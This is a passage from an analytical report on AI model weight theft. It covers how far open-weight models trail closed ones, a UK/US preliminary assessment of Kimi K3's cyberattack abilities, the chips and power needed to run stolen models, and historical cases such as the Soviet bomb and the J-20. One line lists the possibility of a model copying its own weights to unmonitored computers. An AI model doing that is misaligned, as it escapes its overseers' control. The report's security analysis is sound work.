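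The research organisation Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how far open models trail. The index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. It found that since January 2026 they have trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening of the gap.

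A lag in months measures how long ago the leading model reached an open model's level of ability, but not how much the leader has improved since. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does the usual calculation with a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months before GLM-5.2 came out. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

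Public tests may also overrate open models, since developers can prepare for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions stay secret, and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A gap of four months would then be closer to eight. Private tests may underrate open models, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and a poor hosting set-up can make a model look worse than it is.

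Distillation could widen the gap between test scores and real ability if student models learn their teachers' answering style better than their skill. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to" match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

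The size of the lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, though the test uses only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models of similar performance and put the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2026), reports that this gap had narrowed during the year. Models with similar average performance can still differ greatly on the hardest tasks.

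Once a model is good enough to use, a few months' lag might not matter much for many purposes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 when it caused a sensation in January 2025, but they think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. An eight-month-old model could serve a finance ministry well if it wants to automate its paperwork, but might not be good enough for a cyber command whose opponent has a newer one.

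### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks and published the results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 beat GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model in this field, but performed far below the newest closed models.

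One set of tasks came from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a flaw, and the model tries to turn it into a working attack. The model can progress from crashing the program to the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

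K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. These averages probably understate the difference, because the later steps take longer and require more specialised knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains.

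K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models. From that one success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way into the network. Before K3, only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed the exercise.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions sold to customers have them on. The scores therefore overstate how much more help an ordinary attacker would get from an American model than from K3. A government that owns or controls one of the American models could switch its safeguards off and get the full advantage over K3. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*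 (Callahan, 2026) reported at the end of July that K3's weights were available, so its users can now run it without any outside controls.

The assessment was preliminary and used only a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench and is less certain than the estimates for other models. The simulated network had no defenders and a deliberately planted attack route, and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms. These limitations cast little doubt on the main finding because the gap was large in both exercises.

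The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain K3's weakness. A student model would struggle to learn an ability that safeguards kept out of its teacher's answers. This fits Anthropic's account of Zhipu, which tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models it thought had weaker protection. But Anthropic found that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about the subject. Moonshot may instead have devoted less effort or computing to cyber skills. UK AISI and CAISI did not investigate the cause, so K3's uneven results are only weak evidence of how much distillation contributed to its abilities.

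### Independent rediscovery

Rediscovery is hard to isolate because researchers in different companies read the same papers, change jobs and learn from each other's products which approaches work. One way to estimate its speed is to measure how quickly the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. The halving time of roughly eight months mentioned earlier comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer needs about 2.8 times less computing to match the same model a year later. The study's uncertainty range of five to 14 months corresponds to between 5.3 and 1.8 times less. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the yearly reduction in computing was about fourfold.

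Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that a single rate of algorithmic progress is misleading. They retrained small models without some of the past decade's main innovations and found that most of these had saved little computing. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing. If they are right, a state with modest computing resources benefits from better algorithms much less than the headline figures suggest.

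These rates allow a rough check on the four-month lag. Suppose a follower has a fifth of the computing that the leader used to train its model, learns of every improvement immediately, and gets no more chips. It would match that model after about 19 months if progress is 2.8-fold a year, 14 months if it is fourfold, and nearly three years if it is 1.8-fold. Four months of progress at the 2.8-fold rate reduces the computing needed by only about 30 percent, and the follower needs a reduction of 80 percent.

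According to figures Segal gives, China had about a fifth of America's AI computing in May 2025, yet its open-weight models trail by far less than 19 months. If the laboratories' shares of computing resemble the national ones, better algorithms alone are unlikely to explain so small a gap. Distillation could explain the rest. But the national totals include chips that American companies use to serve customers and to compete with one another, so a Chinese laboratory's computing for a single training run may have been much more than a fifth of an American one's. The gap may also be larger than it appears if public tests overstate the abilities of open models. Reliable figures for the computing used to develop each model would help to settle this.

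### How long a lead can last

On this evidence, a developer that releases its best model can expect open-weight models to match its general performance in roughly four to eight months. To stay four months ahead, a power would have to advance by that much about three times a year for as long as it depended on the lead. A lead in population lasts far longer, because rivals must wait for a new generation to grow up.

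A developer can gain time by keeping a model to itself, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. If it used a new model internally for six months before release, and open models then took four months to match it, its lead would have been ten months. It would give up six months of revenue from the model, and its customers, who might include most of its own country's industry, would have to use an older one. Other developers would also continue to rediscover its methods independently during that time. The lead may last longer in specialised fields. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution even once, so in July 2026 nobody could yet say how many months open models were behind in that skill.

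The leader's options depend on how the followers made their progress. If they rely mainly on distillation, the leader could lengthen its lead by restricting access to its models. If it stopped improving those models for a year, the followers would catch up but might struggle to overtake it. If they rely mainly on their own research, restricting access would achieve little, and the leader could lose its lead if it paused for a year.

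## What else does a state need to use a copied model?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, so anyone can now find out what it takes to run a model as large as one a state might steal. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range, which makes K3 a reasonable stand-in for them. Running one copy is fairly cheap. Matching the number of copies the model's owner can run takes a large share of the world's AI chips, along with electricity, software, staff and organisations that can use the results.

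### Running one copy

A model of this size runs at a useful speed only if its weights sit in the fast memory of specialised AI chips, or accelerators. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory. At one byte per parameter, a model of K3's size would need at least 20 H200s to hold its weights (2,800 gigabytes / 141 = 19.9). That would leave almost no memory for keeping track of each conversation, which the model also needs to do.

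K3 needs fewer chips because Moonshot stores most of the weights in four bits instead of eight. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the files at about 1,561 gigabytes, which would fit on 12 H200s. vLLM is a free program for running models on many chips at once, and the official instructions in its *Kimi K3* (2026) use 16 H200s. Most of the extra memory goes to conversations. Eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips are also enough, although vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) warns that the model barely fits.

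Hyperstack also ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips, which together rent for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Almost any government could afford to run one copy of a K3-sized model at that price, and so could a well-funded criminal group. This weakens a common argument about theft, made in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, that terrorists who stole a frontier model that was very expensive to run would struggle to find the money or equipment to get much out of it. They would certainly struggle to run thousands of copies.

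### How the number of copies grows with chips

On eight GB300 chips, K3 generates 111 tokens a second for a single user, or very roughly 80 English words. On 16 chips it generates 118. Doubling the number of chips therefore makes one conversation only about 6 percent faster. The extra chips mainly let the model handle more conversations at once.

Chips also process far more text when many conversations share them. In vLLM's tests, a large installation processed more than 2,000 tokens per second per chip at its most efficient setting, compared with about 14 per chip when eight chips served a single user. Each conversation runs more slowly at that setting, and the 2,000 figure may include tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. A cautious assumption would be 200 written tokens per second per chip.

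Suppose an AI agent (a copy of the model working through a long task) writes an average of 20 tokens a second. Each chip could then support ten agents. Northflank, another hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends clusters of at least 64 chips for serious use. A 64-chip cluster could run 640 agents, and 10,000 chips could run 100,000. Once a stolen model is running, the number of chips the thief has limits how much work it can do, but not the quality of that work.

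The type of chip matters too. Quilici and colleagues replayed recorded coding sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model of about 1.6 trillion parameters. They ran 384 sessions at once on eight B300 chips and 196 on eight older B200s. A B300 has 50 percent more memory than a B200, but the weights take up the same space on either chip, so the memory left over for conversations roughly doubled. A thief with older chips can run fewer sessions at once because the weights fill a larger share of the memory, and each chip is also slower.

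### Who has the chips

The shares of compute mentioned earlier, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, come from Epoch AI's count of large computing clusters in May 2025. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, published through Oxford in November 2025) puts the European Union's share at 5 percent. It lists computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries together.

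These figures come from a sample. If 1,079,000 is three-quarters of the total, the database covers about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million. Growth between the two counts probably explains part of the difference, but the database clearly misses a lot.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records, that covers chips rather than known clusters. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two estimates use different methods, so China's share has not necessarily fallen from 15 to 10 percent. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate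 is 660,000, about a third of the country's total.

If China stole an American model and both countries devoted all their compute to it, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one on the newer figures, or five on the older ones. The American advantage over the European Union, with its 5 percent share, would be 15 to one. These ratios assume that each country uses all the chips on its territory, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers elsewhere can use many of these machines through cloud services.

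China is short of compute only by comparison with the United States. It has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (a tenth of 17.1 million), and one-fiftieth of those would be enough for about 1,000 installations like Hyperstack's. China would not need new chips for this, since it could run the stolen model on chips that now run its own models. Adding to its total compute would be harder. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. Even American companies, which face no export controls at home, cannot get enough chips, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation.

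For a government that wants to catch up, stealing a model also saves only the cost of training it, not the larger cost of a computing cluster. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run of 2026 would cost $1.1 billion and the leading cluster $5.7 billion. The cluster figure now looks low, since Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a single data centre used by Anthropic in New Carlisle at $35 billion.

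### Electricity and buildings

The New Carlisle data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or roughly 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 32 chips for one copy of K3 would need about 50 kilowatts, which a medium-sized office building could supply. A million chips would need 1.6 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce.

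An ordinary data centre may not be able to house the chips even if the grid can supply the electricity. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reports that a rack of AI servers draws 30 to 100 kilowatts, and sometimes as much as 250. Air cannot cool a rack that draws more than about 100 kilowatts, so the operator has to install liquid cooling. In Clancy and Naugle's model of national AI power, chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers each take a different amount of time to expand. A country that acquires chips quickly can then be limited by a power line or a water supply, which takes years to build.

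Data centres are also fixed targets. On 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. A state that steals a model can hide a copy of the weights almost anywhere, but it cannot easily hide or move the data centres it needs to run the model on a national scale.

### Software, data and people

A thief also needs code to run the model, and good code can make it run much faster. K3 combines two ways of remembering earlier text, so vLLM's engineers had to redesign part of their program to handle it. Moonshot showed them the model's design before release and worked with them on the memory system, while NVIDIA and AMD contributed code for their own chips. Adding a small model that drafts several tokens ahead for K3 to check roughly tripled the speed of a single conversation. A thief wouldn't have the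 owner's help, but someone who can reach the weights may well be able to steal the serving code too.

Without this tuning, good hardware can perform badly. Quilici and colleagues found that in the first week after release, AMD's MI355X chips were unusable for long K3 tasks with the standard version of vLLM. H100-generation chips still ran K3 poorly in August, partly because nobody had concentrated on tuning it for them. Software for Chinese chips is also "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI, so a Chinese agency that stole an American model would probably prefer to run it on NVIDIA chips. Open models make the job easier, though, because engineers who have learned to serve K3 will know much of what they need to run a stolen model of similar design.

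To use a copied model, a state needs data about the tasks it wants done, such as tax records for a finance ministry or intercepted messages for an intelligence service, in a form the model can read. It does not need the model's training data to run it, but it would need training data to build a successor. Abecassis and colleagues say that most training data is public and that the expensive part is material written or labelled by experts, which companies usually keep private.

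A state also needs skilled staff. A few good engineers could run K3 by following published instructions, but improving a frontier model takes a much larger and more specialised group. Abecassis and colleagues give the example of Meta, which appears to have struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

Finally, people have to act on what the model produces. If it finds a flaw in an enemy's network, an agency still has to choose the target, get into the network and decide what to do there. If it designs a better drone, a factory has to build it and soldiers have to learn to use it. Theories of military adoption disagree about which organisations do this well, but Chinese policy at least treats use as a goal. Chan (2026) told the House select committee on China that Beijing was working on everything from chips to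 applications, and that it aimed to put AI to use, not to achieve artificial general intelligence. A state that had already spread AI through its ministries and firms could replace its old model with a stolen one in weeks, while a state that had not would gain little at first.

### When each task needs more computing

Compute would matter even more if better results came mainly from letting models reason for longer. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) examines an extreme case in which training stops improving models at about the level of GPT-5 while the inference used per task rises a hundredfold. The same chips could then handle only 1 percent as many tasks, so the 64-chip cluster that could run 640 agents would run about six.

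In that world, stolen weights would be less attractive, because the thief would still have to pay for inference, the largest part of the cost of using the model. Compute would also affect the quality of the model's answers. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more training compute, until the gains level off. Two states with the same weights could therefore get different answers to a hard question, because one had enough compute to let the model reason for longer. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* therefore argues that the nation with the most chips and power might outcompete a nation that had stolen its model.

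Limited compute matters less to a state that needs only a few excellent answers. Ord makes an exception for someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon, because they could spend all their compute on a small number of tasks. The same applies to a search for one decisive flaw in an adversary's communications. A thief with a seventh of the victim's compute could still give that search as much reasoning time as the victim would, if it put other work aside. Compute limits a thief most when it wants to automate an economy or run cyber operations against thousands of targets at once.

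The supply of inference is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for long tasks. Newer chips therefore increase the number of agents that can run by more than they increase raw computing capacity, which favours states that can buy these chips.

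### How a static copy loses value

Weights do not wear out, so a stolen model can do the same work a year later, but its value falls relative to the models everyone else can use. If a state steals a model on its release day and free models match it four months later, as they recently have on average, its advantage over them lasts four months. If engineers need six weeks to get the stolen model running well, two and a half months are left. If the free models catch up steadily instead of all at once, the advantage also shrinks during that time.

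This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Developers keep publishing strong models at the present pace. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press them to stop once open models become dangerous enough, and then a stolen copy would keep its value for longer.
- The average lag applies to the skill that the thief wants. K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution suggests that a copy of a leading model could keep an advantage in cyberattack well beyond four months.
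- The thief uses the copy as it is. A capable laboratory could train it further on its own data and methods, so that the copy became the starting point for something better.
- The thief would otherwise rely on free models. A Chinese laboratory with a strong unreleased model of its own would gain less than a country with none.

The stolen model also falls behind its owner's newer models. According to Epoch AI's index, the best models improved almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, so a copy made now becomes outdated faster than one made in 2023 would have.

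A stolen model also becomes expensive to run compared with newer ones. According to Epoch AI, the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a user could get the same performance for about half the price after four months. A thief with few chips would do better to switch to a newer, more efficient free model, even if the stolen one was just as capable.

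### Banerjee's reasons to steal, or not to

These other requirements raise the question of why a state would steal a model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee lists possible motives and doubts several of them.

Selling access to a stolen model would probably not be profitable. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price, and if the model was unreleased, its owner could release it and undercut the thief. Selling the weights to another government might bring in $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts that many governments would pay that much for a model that free ones would soon match.

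He also thinks the weights reveal little about how to build the next model. They show the copied model's architecture but not most of the methods used to train it. A model trained on its developer's internal documents would be an exception, since a thief might be able to extract the company's secrets from it. One reader objected that current models do not seem able to describe how they were made, so this probably depends on what the developer put in the training data.

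The other motives on Banerjee's list concern what the holder can do with the model. A thief could remove its safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. An activist could publish it on principle, but a state would be unlikely to, because the victim might prove the theft and the diplomatic damage could be serious. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret phrase, then test a suspected copy by typing the phrase into it. He also includes the possibility that the model copies its own weights to computers where nobody monitors it.

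Most of the objections are commercial, so they matter less to an intelligence service that isn't trying to make money. Such a service might also value two benefits that Banerjee does not discuss. First, it can use a stolen copy privately and permanently, whereas an American company can monitor what its customers ask and cut them off. Second, if the victim's government relies on the same model, the service can study the weights to find inputs that make the model fail. This takes only a few chips and remains useful for as long as the government uses the model, however capable free models become.

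### Unreleased models that speed up AI research

Banerjee's strongest reason for theft is to obtain an unreleased model that makes AI research much faster. He imagines OpenAI using a future GPT-8 internally to do research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by as much, which Banerjee thinks would make it dramatically easier to leapfrog the leader. If he is right, it matters much less that a stolen model usually loses value as free models catch up, because the thief would use the months before then to make discoveries it could keep.

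The factor of five is only an illustration. The acceleration in Epoch AI's index since April 2024 may have causes other than AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. More chips are another possible cause, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole. Isolating the effect of AI assistance would require comparing similar research teams with and without the model, while giving both the same compute. Thiergart and colleagues designed their security standard for a laboratory close to automating its research, which shows that some specialists take the possibility seriously but is not evidence of how large the effect is.

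Even if a model really made researchers' work five times faster, research as a whole would speed up less, because researchers also wait for chips to run their experiments. Suppose a project at the leading laboratory takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 60 thinking and programming and 40 waiting for chips. If the model makes the thinking and programming five times faster, the project takes 52 days (60 / 5 + 40), a speed-up of about 1.9. If the thief has fewer chips, its researchers might spend 30 days working and 70 waiting. With the same stolen model, their project takes 76 days (30 / 5 + 70), a speed-up of about 1.3.

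These proportions are invented, and a good enough model might design experiments that need less computing. But if chips are the bottleneck, the stolen model helps its owner more than the thief, and the thief falls further behind, though more slowly than it would have without the theft. To overtake the owner, the thief would need some other advantage, such as better methods or a willingness to take risks that the owner avoids. The thief would still gain on third countries, which have neither the model nor the speed-up. At 1.3 times the normal pace, ten months of exclusive use would give it three extra months of research, which it would keep after free models had given everyone else the same assistance.

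## Did stolen or copied technologies change the balance of power before?

Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Chinese hackers took files on American stealth fighters from 2007 onwards, but in 2019 China still lacked the engines to build an equal aircraft. The table compares these thefts with two cases in which knowledge spread more openly. All four cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often copying succeeds, but they give a good idea of what a copier needs besides information.

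| Case | What the copier obtained | What it still had to build | Time saved | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Scientific reports and a bomb design | Uranium mines, reactors and a plutonium industry | Perhaps one to two years | Ended the American monopoly |
| American textile mills, 1790 | One emigrant's knowledge of British machines | The machines, mills and a workforce | Unknown, probably years | Little for decades |
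| Aircraft carriers, 1918 to 1942 | A publicly known idea and, for Japan, British training | Ships, aircraft, crews and a new way of fighting | Unknown | Japan and the United States overtook Britain |
| Chinese stealth fighters, from the late 1990s | About 50 terabytes of American data | Engines, software and precision manufacturing | Disputed | Narrowed the American lead slowly |

### The Soviet atomic bomb

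The first important atomic secret reached Moscow in October 1941. It was a report in which British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible with 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The Soviet government did nothing with it for about a year. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives two reasons for the delay. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected that his British spies were feeding him disinformation. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would run the Soviet project, saw the report only in late 1942.

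Kurchatov could use the stolen information because the Soviet Union already had excellent nuclear physicists. In 1941 two of them had independently calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material. Later Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, supplied much more detail, and Kurchatov chose to follow the American route, according to The New York Review of Books. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that two historians had identified another spy at Los Alamos, an engineer named Oscar Seborer.

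Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are rough. Holloway believes that the stolen secrets saved "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a company blog and a weaker source, puts the consensus of historians and Russian physicists at one to two years. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin argues that the shortage of uranium and the ruined state of heavy industry, rather than physics, slowed the project most, which supports a low estimate. An American-led trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. In 1945 a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, so the find may have been worth about as much as the spying.

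Even with a copied design, the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people by 1951, including about 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe. Stalin had told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. Gordin thinks American forecasters went wrong mainly because they did not allow for a ruler who could force an impoverished economy to serve a single project. Even so, the Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima to test its copy, longer than the three and a half years the Americans had taken to build the original.

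If espionage saved one to two years, the Soviet Union would otherwise have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz had predicted a Soviet bomb in about 1951 without allowing for spies. The theft therefore hastened the end of an American monopoly that would soon have ended anyway. A year or two could still have mattered a great deal, since the Korean War began in June 1950.

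### British textile machinery

In the 18th century Britain tried to keep its lead in textiles by banning the export of textile machinery and forbidding skilled workers to take their trades abroad. Samuel Slater had been apprenticed to a business partner of Richard Arkwright, the pioneer of water-powered cotton spinning. In 1789 he sailed for New York without any drawings. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already had some spinning machines, but nobody could get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them with the help of local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power, 19 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill.

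Brown had the machines before Slater arrived, but he lacked someone who had spent years running them. Customs officers who could seize a machine at the docks couldn't confiscate what Slater knew. Two decades later Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills, studied their power looms and had a version built in Massachusetts. Britain lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

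The leaks did little to weaken Britain's position for a long time. British firms kept improving their machines, and Britain remained the world's largest cotton manufacturer for most of the 19th century. When the United States overtook Britain as an industrial power late in that century, it had a larger population and vast natural resources, which mattered much more than Slater's spinning machines. The case therefore shows how badly a state can fail to keep skilled people's knowledge at home, but it is weak evidence that copying can overturn a balance of power.

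### Aircraft carriers and adoption capacity

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The British were the best in the world at using battleships, and they wanted carriers mainly so that aircraft could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. Britain sent a mission to Japan in 1921 to train its naval airmen. In April 1942 Japanese carrier aircraft sank HMS *Hermes*, one of the first ships designed as a carrier.

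The aircraft carrier is a central example in Horowitz (2018), *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. According to Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation and its effect on the balance of power depend on the money and organisational change needed to adopt it. The financial requirement depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the technology has a commercial market or only military uses. Organisationally, an innovation is harder to adopt if it changes what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

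A costly innovation that fits existing practices tends to favour rich, established powers. One that requires deep reorganisation is more likely to change the balance of power, because the leading power may be the least willing to reorganise. Aircraft carrier warfare is costly and also requires deep reorganisation. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed, and in 2018 China was only beginning to become competent after about 20 years of work.

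The theory is hard to use for predictions. Horowitz concedes that arguments about an organisation's culture can become circular, because people may not know whether a force can adopt something until it has tried. The British case also has another explanation, since the air force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI systems built for specific tasks. He compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine because it improves many other technologies. He described two possible futures. If military AI grows out of commercial AI, it will spread fast and no state will keep a lead in quality for long, so states will compete on quantity. If the important military uses have no civilian counterpart, as may be true of software that coordinates a whole battle, they will spread slowly and the first state to adopt them will gain more.

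He expected the cost of computing to influence which future came about. Training an advanced system takes a lot of hardware, but the finished system is software that needs far less. He thought that if training stayed too expensive for companies in most countries, AI would spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage, so most advances would spread slowly. He mentioned that companies were publishing AI software, but open-weight models such as Kimi K3 have weakened the link between the cost of training and the speed of spread more than his scenarios suggest. His point about quantity has held up better, because states that run the same model still differ in how many copies they can run.

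### China and the stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become much harder to copy, even for a state with stolen designs. Copying saves time and money only if the knowledge is easy to transfer and the copier has laboratories, factories and experienced staff that can use it, which Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. They argue that industrial powers a century ago usually met both conditions, but that the growing complexity of weapons has since made them harder to meet.

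Their example of easy copying is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building its own warships, and its naval yards had kept working on outdated designs for two years after learning of the new concept. It still matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years, with help from its civilian steel and chemical industries. By the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the German fleet had matched the British in quality, and 2.3 percent of its shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 percent of British ones. But Britain brought 28 modern battleships to Germany's 16 and kept control of the sea.

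China had far more help when it tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for stealth fighters. China also recruited former Western engineers, examined an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and bought Russian fighters and engines. The resulting fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 20 years after work began, which is roughly as long as the F-22 took.

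In 2019 Gilli and Gilli judged that the J-20 was still inferior. China had spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, yet one of the engines intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test, and the engineers could not find the main cause. Each J-20 cost an estimated $100 million to $120 million, compared with $143 million for an F-22. Gilli and Gilli call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but their figures give 16 to 30 percent.

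They attribute these troubles to the tiny errors that can ruin a modern weapon. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. The F-22 also runs on 1.7 million lines of software. In Gady's *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli adds that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out how to make certain materials, or contain instructions that make little sense to an outsider. Much of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it from experience and cannot fully write it down. The United States lost such knowledge itself and spent ten years and more than $90 million reproducing a material for its nuclear warheads, because few records survived and most of the experts had left.

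### Replies to Gilli and Gilli

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) replies that export controls and intellectual property rules also slow copying, because they limit China's access to the industrial equipment it would need to imitate American weapons. The article adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, which also spreads technology. If legal barriers explain much of China's difficulty, the weapons' complexity explains less of it, and a state that evaded the controls might catch up faster than Gilli and Gilli expect.

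Others think that espionage helped China more than Gilli and Gilli allow. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter* cites James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, who says that espionage significantly advanced the J-20 and saved China time and resources. Gilli and Gilli agree that stolen designs help, so the dispute is over how much. Comparing the J-20 with the F-22 cannot settle it, because the United States started with a far stronger aircraft industry, while China had experience of producing only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Taking 20 years would be a large saving if China would otherwise have needed 35, but nobody knows how long it would have needed without any foreign help.

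Political scientists have also objected that a state can copy almost anything if its leaders want it enough. Stalin's atomic bomb supports this objection. Gilli and Gilli accept that determination could be enough in the first half of the 20th century, but say that it no longer was for the Soviet Union by the 1970s. Their evidence on the J-20 ends in early 2019. China has since built the aircraft in large numbers and fitted it with Chinese engines, which fits their view that a rival can catch up given enough time and effort. Horowitz gives a stronger reason not to generalise from this case. He calls stealth an outlier, uniquely difficult to copy compared with other military technologies of the past few hundred years.

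### Blueprints and weights

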